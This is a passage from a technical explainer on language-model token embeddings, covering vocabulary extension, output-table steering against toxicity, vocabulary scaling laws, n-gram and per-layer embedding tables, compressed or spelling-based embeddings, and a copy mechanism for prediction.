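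Smith and colleagues then trained only the new rows on 600 billion tokens, which restored the average to 43.7. Training the whole model on another 400 billion tokens raised it to 48.3, above the original score, but the additional training could explain the gain.

They also tried training the copied rows along with the new ones while the layers stayed frozen:

| Test | Only new rows trained | All rows trained |
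|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| MATH500 (written solutions) | 49.4 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval+ (writing code) | 43.9 | 1.8 |
| Share of texts without repetitive loops | 0.92 | 0.19 |

Multiple-choice scores didn't reveal the damage because those tests only require the model to rank a few answer letters, while writing code requires it to choose from the whole vocabulary hundreds of times in a row. Smith and colleagues suspect that the copied rows drifted away from the values the frozen layers were adapted to. The output gradients could cause this drift, because the training text focused on languages such as Hindi, so tokens used mainly in code would rarely be the correct ones.

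If the new tokenizer was trained separately, its tokens may not correspond to whole sequences of old ones, so developers need another way to relate the two vocabularies. FOCUS sets each new token's embedding to a weighted average of the embeddings of similar old tokens, with similarity measured in a separate set of word vectors. Other methods train a network to predict the new embeddings. In the Hindi comparison, FOCUS did worse than averaging the pieces, but Joshi and colleagues used ready-made word vectors, whereas the original method trains them with the new tokenizer.

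A model's own layers can also supply the starting vector. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) looks for the earliest layer at which the model has combined a word's pieces into a representation of the whole word. It then applies two rotations, fitted on existing tokens, to turn the hidden state at the last piece into an input row and an output row. This uses information about the whole word that an average of its pieces lacks.

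New tokens can represent things other than text. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) adds thousands of tokens that encode items to recommend, and trains only their rows before fine-tuning the model. The paper also cites earlier work in which training new rows in an otherwise frozen model was enough to teach it to call tools or recognize particular visual concepts. As long as the other weights stay frozen, new input rows can't affect how the model processes ordinary text, though new output rows can still lower the probabilities of old tokens.

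### Steering through the output table

Instead of editing individual rows, we can apply one transformation to all of them. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, replace each output vector e with e + εWe, where W is a learned d-by-d matrix and ε sets the strength. With a negative ε, the same matrix steers in the opposite direction. The new logit is

h · (e + εWe) = (h + εWᵀh) · e

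Transforming the whole output table therefore has the same effect as transforming the last hidden state. If the input and output share a tied table, the method can transform the hidden state instead and leave the input vectors unchanged.

With W, the change in a token's logit depends on h, so the method can make a word less likely in one context and not in another. Adding the same vector s to every last hidden state would be simpler, but it would change each token's logit by s · e in every context. For GPT-2 large, W has 1.6 million parameters, or 0.2% of the model. Han and colleagues trained W to raise the probability of desirable texts when ε is positive and of undesirable texts when ε is negative.

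The method was tested on 10,000 harmless prompts that sometimes lead to toxic text. A separate classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations, and GPT-2 large measured their perplexity.

| Method | Model parameters | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 117 million | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Han and colleagues' method | 117 million | 12.9% | 36.9 |
| Han and colleagues' method | 762 million | 8.9% | 28.3 |
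| Fixed change to each token's logit | 762 million | 15.4% | 18.3 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 762 million | 21.0% | 21.1 |
| DExperts, which uses two additional models | 762 million | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The matrix reduced toxicity more than the other methods in this table, but it raised the small model's perplexity by 45%. A fixed change to each token's logit achieved much of the reduction, so much of the task seems to be avoiding certain words. Human raters found no difference in toxicity between Han and colleagues' method and DExperts in 56.5% of cases. They preferred Han and colleagues' method in 24.0% of cases and DExperts in 19.5%.

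Results for sentiment were mixed. When the goal was to continue a positive prompt with negative text, 54.8% of the large model's continuations were still positive, compared with 36.0% for DExperts. The matrix acts only after all the layers, so at each step it can only reweight tokens based on the final hidden state. Steering vectors added in earlier layers can also change what the later layers compute.

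### Why a new vector doesn't rewrite the facts

Suppose we try to make a model with separate input and output tables place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by replacing the input row for " Paris" with the row for " Rome". The model now processes every text about Paris as if it were about Rome, which changes far more than one fact. Yet it can still complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with " Paris", because this prompt doesn't contain the edited token and the output row is unchanged. In a tied model, which uses one table for both input and output, the edit would also make the two tokens equally probable in every context.

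An input embedding mainly lets the model's layers recognize a name. Most of what the model has learned about the person or thing it names is in the layers' weights. For example, Andrey Bochkov's models had frozen input embeddings, so they had to store everything they learned elsewhere.

Many names don't have their own row in the embedding matrix. In an example from *Defragmenting Language Models*, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model combines the first two pieces in its first layer and completes the name in its fifth. Editing the row for any of these tokens would also affect every other word that contains it.

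If a person's name is a single token, we could train its row of the embedding matrix until the model gives a new answer to one question, such as where the person was born. But the layers use the same row to retrieve the person's profession, nationality and other facts, so the edit may change these too. It would also affect everyone else with the same name. The edit would have no effect where a text refers to the person by a description, or where the name is in capitals or another script and so has different tokens.

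## Choosing vocabulary and width, and designs that change the trade

Developers fix the vocabulary size V and the width d before training. With a larger vocabulary, the tokenizer splits fewer words and turns the same text into fewer tokens, so the model runs its layers fewer times. But the input and output embedding tables need more rows, the average token occurs less often in training, and the model computes more logits for every prediction.

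Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, measured how much a larger vocabulary shortens text. They built tokenizers with vocabularies from about a thousand to about a million tokens and fitted a formula for the number of tokens per character:

f(V) = 0.0064 (ln V)² − 0.1581 ln V + 1.2047

The table below applies this formula to a model with a width of 4,096 and 7 billion parameters outside its token tables. Almost all the additional computation comes from the output step, which takes V times d multiplications per token.

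| Vocabulary | Characters per token | Computation for the same text |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3.0 | 30% more than with 32,000 |
| 32,000 | 3.9 | – |
| 128,000 | 4.3 | 4% less |
| 256,000 | 4.4 | 2% more |

The savings run out because the most common letter sequences get tokens first, and each further token covers a rarer sequence. Rare tokens are also hard to learn because their vectors receive few updates during training. In *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models*, Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens of text. They found that 97.6% of the token vectors received more than 100 updates when the vocabulary was 32,000, but only 7.3% did when it was 2 million.

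### The vocabulary scaling law

To find the best vocabulary for a given amount of computation, Tao and colleagues trained six groups of models with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the token tables. Within each group, only the vocabulary varied, from 4,000 to 96,000 tokens. The usual loss would have favored small vocabularies, because a model that chooses among more tokens has a higher loss per token even if it predicts the text equally well. They therefore compared each token's predicted probability with its overall frequency:

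L = −(average of ln [p(token given the context) / p(token)])

For each compute budget C, measured in arithmetic operations, "Scaling Laws with Vocabulary" picked the model with the lowest loss L and fitted power laws to those models. The best number of parameters was 0.08 × C^0.50 outside the embedding tables and 0.20 × C^0.42 in one table. A table should therefore grow more slowly than the rest of the model, becoming about seven times as large when the rest becomes ten times as large. Part of that growth comes from the model's greater width.

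Their best-known prediction is for Llama 2 70B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000. Training a model of this size on the ideal amount of text takes about 7.1 × 10²³ operations. For this budget, the law gives a table of 1.7 billion parameters (the rounded coefficients above give 2.1 billion). Dividing by the width of 8,192 gives about 212,000 tokens. Two other methods, based on the derivative of the number of operations and on a formula for the loss, gave 231,000 and 218,000.

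Tao and colleagues tested the law only on much smaller models, with 2.87 billion parameters outside the tables. At equal computation, they compared 32,000 tokens with the predicted optimum:

| Amount of training text | Predicted vocabulary | Average score with 32,000 | With the predicted vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 24,000 | 43.2 | 43.9 |
| Ideal for the model's size | 35,000 | 47.9 | 48.5 |
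| More than ideal | 43,000 | 50.3 | 51.6 |

The model with the predicted vocabulary did better in all three comparisons. But if the two models' errors are independent, each difference has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so only the last is clearly larger than chance would explain.

The predictions for the largest models also depend on extrapolation. The formula for tokens per character reaches its minimum at a vocabulary of about 230,000 and then rises, which would mean that a larger vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens. Real tokenizers don't behave like this, which is a reason to distrust the predicted vocabulary of 356,000 to 389,000 tokens for a 300-billion-parameter model. The law also doesn't help with choosing the width, because Tao and colleagues took the width as given for each model size.

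### Vocabularies in 2025 and 2026

The law suggested that most models of its time had too few tokens. Recent small models have far more than it recommends:

| Model | Vocabulary | Prediction for a similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (2025) | 262,144 | below 37,000 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (2026) | 248,320 | 60,000 to 91,000 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 151,936 | 142,000 to 154,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion (2026) | 129,280 | above 356,000 |

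Small models have large vocabularies for good reasons. Tao and colleagues used English text, whereas Gemma and Qwen models must handle many languages and scripts. Developers also reuse one tokenizer for a whole family, and they train small models on far more text than the law assumes. More text raises the best vocabulary size. For models with 302 million parameters outside the tables, the best size rose from 16,000 to 24,000 when text was abundant and fell to 10,000 when it was scarce. Even so, Tao and colleagues advised against enlarging the vocabulary to suit more training text, because a larger vocabulary makes the finished model more expensive to run.

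The last row of the table isn't a fair test of the law, which is based on models that use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model with the same vocabulary as V4-Pro, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. If we count only these, its vocabulary is close to the law's prediction for a 30-billion-parameter model.

### More input vectors without a wider output

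A model can look up one row among millions almost as cheaply as one among thousands, so some researchers enlarge only the input side.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, add vectors for pairs and triples of consecutive tokens. At the position of " cat" in "The cat", the model adds three things: the usual row for " cat", a row for the pair "The cat", and a row for the triple that ends there. GPT-2's vocabulary would allow 2.5 billion pairs, so the method makes many pairs share a row. It turns each pair into a number and keeps the remainder after division by the number of rows, m. With GPT-2's token numbers and 12.8 million rows, "The cat" gives

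3,797 + 464 × 50,257 = 23,323,045

and the remainder is 10,523,045, which is the row to look up. About 200 possible pairs share each row, although most of them never occur in text.

If the number of rows, m, is 64 times V, the remainder depends on the earlier token only through its number modulo 64, so the table can't distinguish thousands of preceding tokens. In the experiments, this choice of m reduced the improvement in loss from 0.036 to 0.012.

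With 12.8 million rows, a 400-million-parameter model reached the same training loss as an ordinary model with a billion parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters, the additional table lowered the loss from 2.554 to 2.472, while arithmetic per token rose by only 0.4% and training ran 4.6% slower. But the table had about 13 billion parameters, ten times as many as the original model, so these gains are at nearly equal computation but not at equal parameters. The gains also grow slowly with the number of rows, m. In a version with pairs only, the loss was 2.6754 − 0.0256 log₁₀ m, so ten times as many rows lower it by about 0.026.

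A larger output vocabulary helped less reliably. Huang and colleagues trained models on an artificial language with three letters. Reading three letters at a time helped models of every size, but predicting three at a time helped large models and harmed small ones.

Yu and colleagues avoid shared rows by storing vectors only for common sequences of two to five tokens. Their method, SCONE, also addresses the lack of training for rare entries. During training, a second transformer computes each sequence's vector from the ordinary token vectors, so what it learns from one sequence also helps with others. After training, the developers run this transformer once on every sequence and store the results. The finished model finds the longest stored sequence that ends at the current token and uses its vector in place of the token's own.

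The table shows the average perplexity on eleven text collections, where lower is better.

| Parameters in the finished model, without stored vectors | Stored sequences | Parameters in the helper | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | none | none | 16.08 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 1.8 billion | 15.13 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 0.6 billion | 15.19 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 14.58 |
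| 1.9 billion | none | none | 14.60 |

After training, the fourth model matches the last one with about half the computation per token. But its vectors take up 7.7 terabytes of disk space, and its training used 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 1.9 billion for the last model. In smaller experiments, Yu and colleagues matched the number of parameters during training, and SCONE did as well as or better than the ordinary models. They didn't match the computation during training, which is higher for SCONE because the helper processes a short sequence for each position.

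Both methods use input vectors for short sequences as well as single tokens, and these vectors can store properties of the sequences. For example, a name split into two tokens can have its own vector, so the first layers no longer have to assemble it. But the model still adds or substitutes these vectors in a hidden state of width d, so the hidden state can't hold more properties at the same time. The methods also don't change which predictions the output table can express.

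### Supplying token information inside the layers

In an ordinary model, the hidden state must carry all the information about a token that later layers use. Google's Gemma 3n (2025), a model for phones and laptops, also stores a small vector for every token in every layer. Each layer looks up its vector for the current token, scales the vector's coordinates according to the hidden state, applies a linear transformation, and adds the result to the hidden state. This gives the layers more capacity to store token properties. It may also free part of the hidden state for other information, although the width stays the same.

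The smaller version has about 5 billion parameters but needs about as much fast memory as a 2-billion-parameter model, because the extra vectors can stay in ordinary memory. Google's announcement didn't compare it with an otherwise identical model, so it doesn't show how much the vectors improve predictions for the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes DeepSeek's Engram, which combines lookups inside the network with vectors for token sequences. Engram maps each short sequence to several rows of a large memory and merges the retrieved vectors with the hidden state. Because these vectors depend only on the last few tokens, they may be wrong for the context, as when a familiar phrase is part of an unfamiliar name. A gate that depends on the hidden state can then reduce their influence.

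The memory is meant to store fixed knowledge so that the layers don't have to reconstruct it. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* also examines how to divide a fixed number of parameters between this memory and a model's experts. Huang and colleagues didn't make this comparison, because they added the larger table without removing parameters elsewhere. They did suspect that the benefits of experts and embeddings overlap, because the improvement in benchmark scores shrank from 1.4 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 0.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek used its findings on dividing parameters between memory and experts to design a 27-billion-parameter model. Meituan's LongCat team also moved parameters from experts to embeddings in a 2026 model.

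### Smaller tables

Other designs make the input table smaller. ALBERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2020, replaces the V-by-d table with two matrices, as Shravan explains. The first gives each token a short vector of E numbers, and the second expands this vector to width d. The number of parameters falls from Vd to VE + Ed. With an E of 128, GPT-2 small would need 6.5 million parameters for its token embeddings instead of 38.6 million.

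This saves storage but adds no capacity. All token vectors lie in a subspace of E dimensions, so by the Welch bound their typical cosine is at least about 0.088, compared with a bound of 0.036 at the full width of 768. Later layers can still use all d dimensions. But if the output layer also uses the short vectors, its rank falls to E, and Godey and Artzi's experiments with narrow output layers show that this can hurt performance.

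Shravan's Kronecker Embeddings, the spelling-based input vectors described earlier, store no learned vector for individual tokens. In the small test model, each token starts as a list of 4,096 numbers, one for each combination of 256 byte values and 16 positions. A token with L bytes has 1/√L in the L entries that match its bytes and their positions, and zeros elsewhere. The cosine between the lists for two tokens of equal length is therefore the share of positions where their bytes match, which is 5/6 for "nation" and "notion". After a normalization step, one learned matrix maps the list to the model's width.

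The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions from letters in particular positions. However training changes the matrix, the difference between the vectors for "nation" and "notion" points in the same direction as the difference between those for "cat" and "cot". These vectors identify tokens with few parameters, but they can hold little information unrelated to spelling.

Shravan's method doesn't give every token a distinct vector. For large models, it reads only the first 32 bytes of each token, which covers at least 99.8% of the tokens in six vocabularies. Many of the remaining tokens are long runs of spaces, and by the method's formula, any two runs longer than 32 spaces have the same vector. This contradicts Shravan's statement that the remaining tokens still have distinct vectors.

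At a vocabulary of 131,072 and a width of 4,096, the method replaces 537 million input parameters with 34 million. In the 120-billion-parameter model that Shravan uses as an example, this saves about 0.4% of all parameters. The share would be larger in a small model, but small models usually have tied embeddings, and the method requires a separate output table. The test model therefore had 3.1 million more parameters than the tied model it outperformed. Both models trained on the same amount of text, and each training step took 1.2% longer with the computed vectors.

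Giving similar spellings similar vectors may help a model handle typing errors. When Shravan changed one or two letters in each of 110 prompts, the most likely next token stayed the same for 61 prompts with the computed vectors and 52 with the trained table. This test used only one trained model of each kind.

### A second route to the prediction

Unlike these input designs, Yang and colleagues' average of several softmaxes and the copy component in Godey and Artzi's Copy-Paste Language Models make the output more expressive.

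The component computes a query vector from the current hidden state and a key vector from each earlier one. A softmax over their dot products gives every earlier position a probability, and a token's copy probability is the sum over all positions where it occurs. The final prediction mixes this with the ordinary one:

p = (1 − λ) p_ordinary + λ p_copy

The model computes λ in two steps. An extra entry in the output table sets the initial weight on copying, and an extra key lets the model skip copying if nothing in the text fits.

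Adding the copy component avoids restrictions such as the parallelogram formed by the output vectors for "king", "woman", "queen" and "man", which prevented a model from giving "king" and "woman" 50% each. Suppose the ordinary output gives all four words 25%, only "king" and "woman" occur in the story, and the copy component gives each of them 50%. If the copy component has weight λ = 0.9, "king" and "woman" each receive 47.5%, and the other two receive 2.5% each. The copy component's keys come from the text itself, so the fixed relations between output vectors no longer apply to the whole prediction.

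Godey and Artzi trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, the component added only about 0.5% to the parameters and 3% to the computation. With it, the model reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times as fast. It averaged 63.1 on seven benchmarks, against 62.5 for the ordinary model, with a larger gain on LAMBADA (from 44.5 to 46.9), where the missing word often appears earlier in the passage.

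The gains were greater in models whose attention reaches only the last 256 tokens. These models learned twice as fast with the copy component, and their accuracy at finding a number hidden in texts of up to 64,000 tokens rose from 14.3% to 99.4%. The component can see all earlier positions, so much of this improvement must come from access to distant text and is little evidence about the output table.

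The component also improved predictions of tokens that the model did not copy. The less compressed gradient may explain this, but Godey and Artzi also found that fewer attention heads handled copying (4 instead of 13 to 15 in one test), which may have left the layers more capacity for other work.

Copying can't help the first time a word appears in a text, so the model still depends on the ordinary output table then. In the web text used for training, about 60% of tokens had already occurred within the same 4,000-token context.
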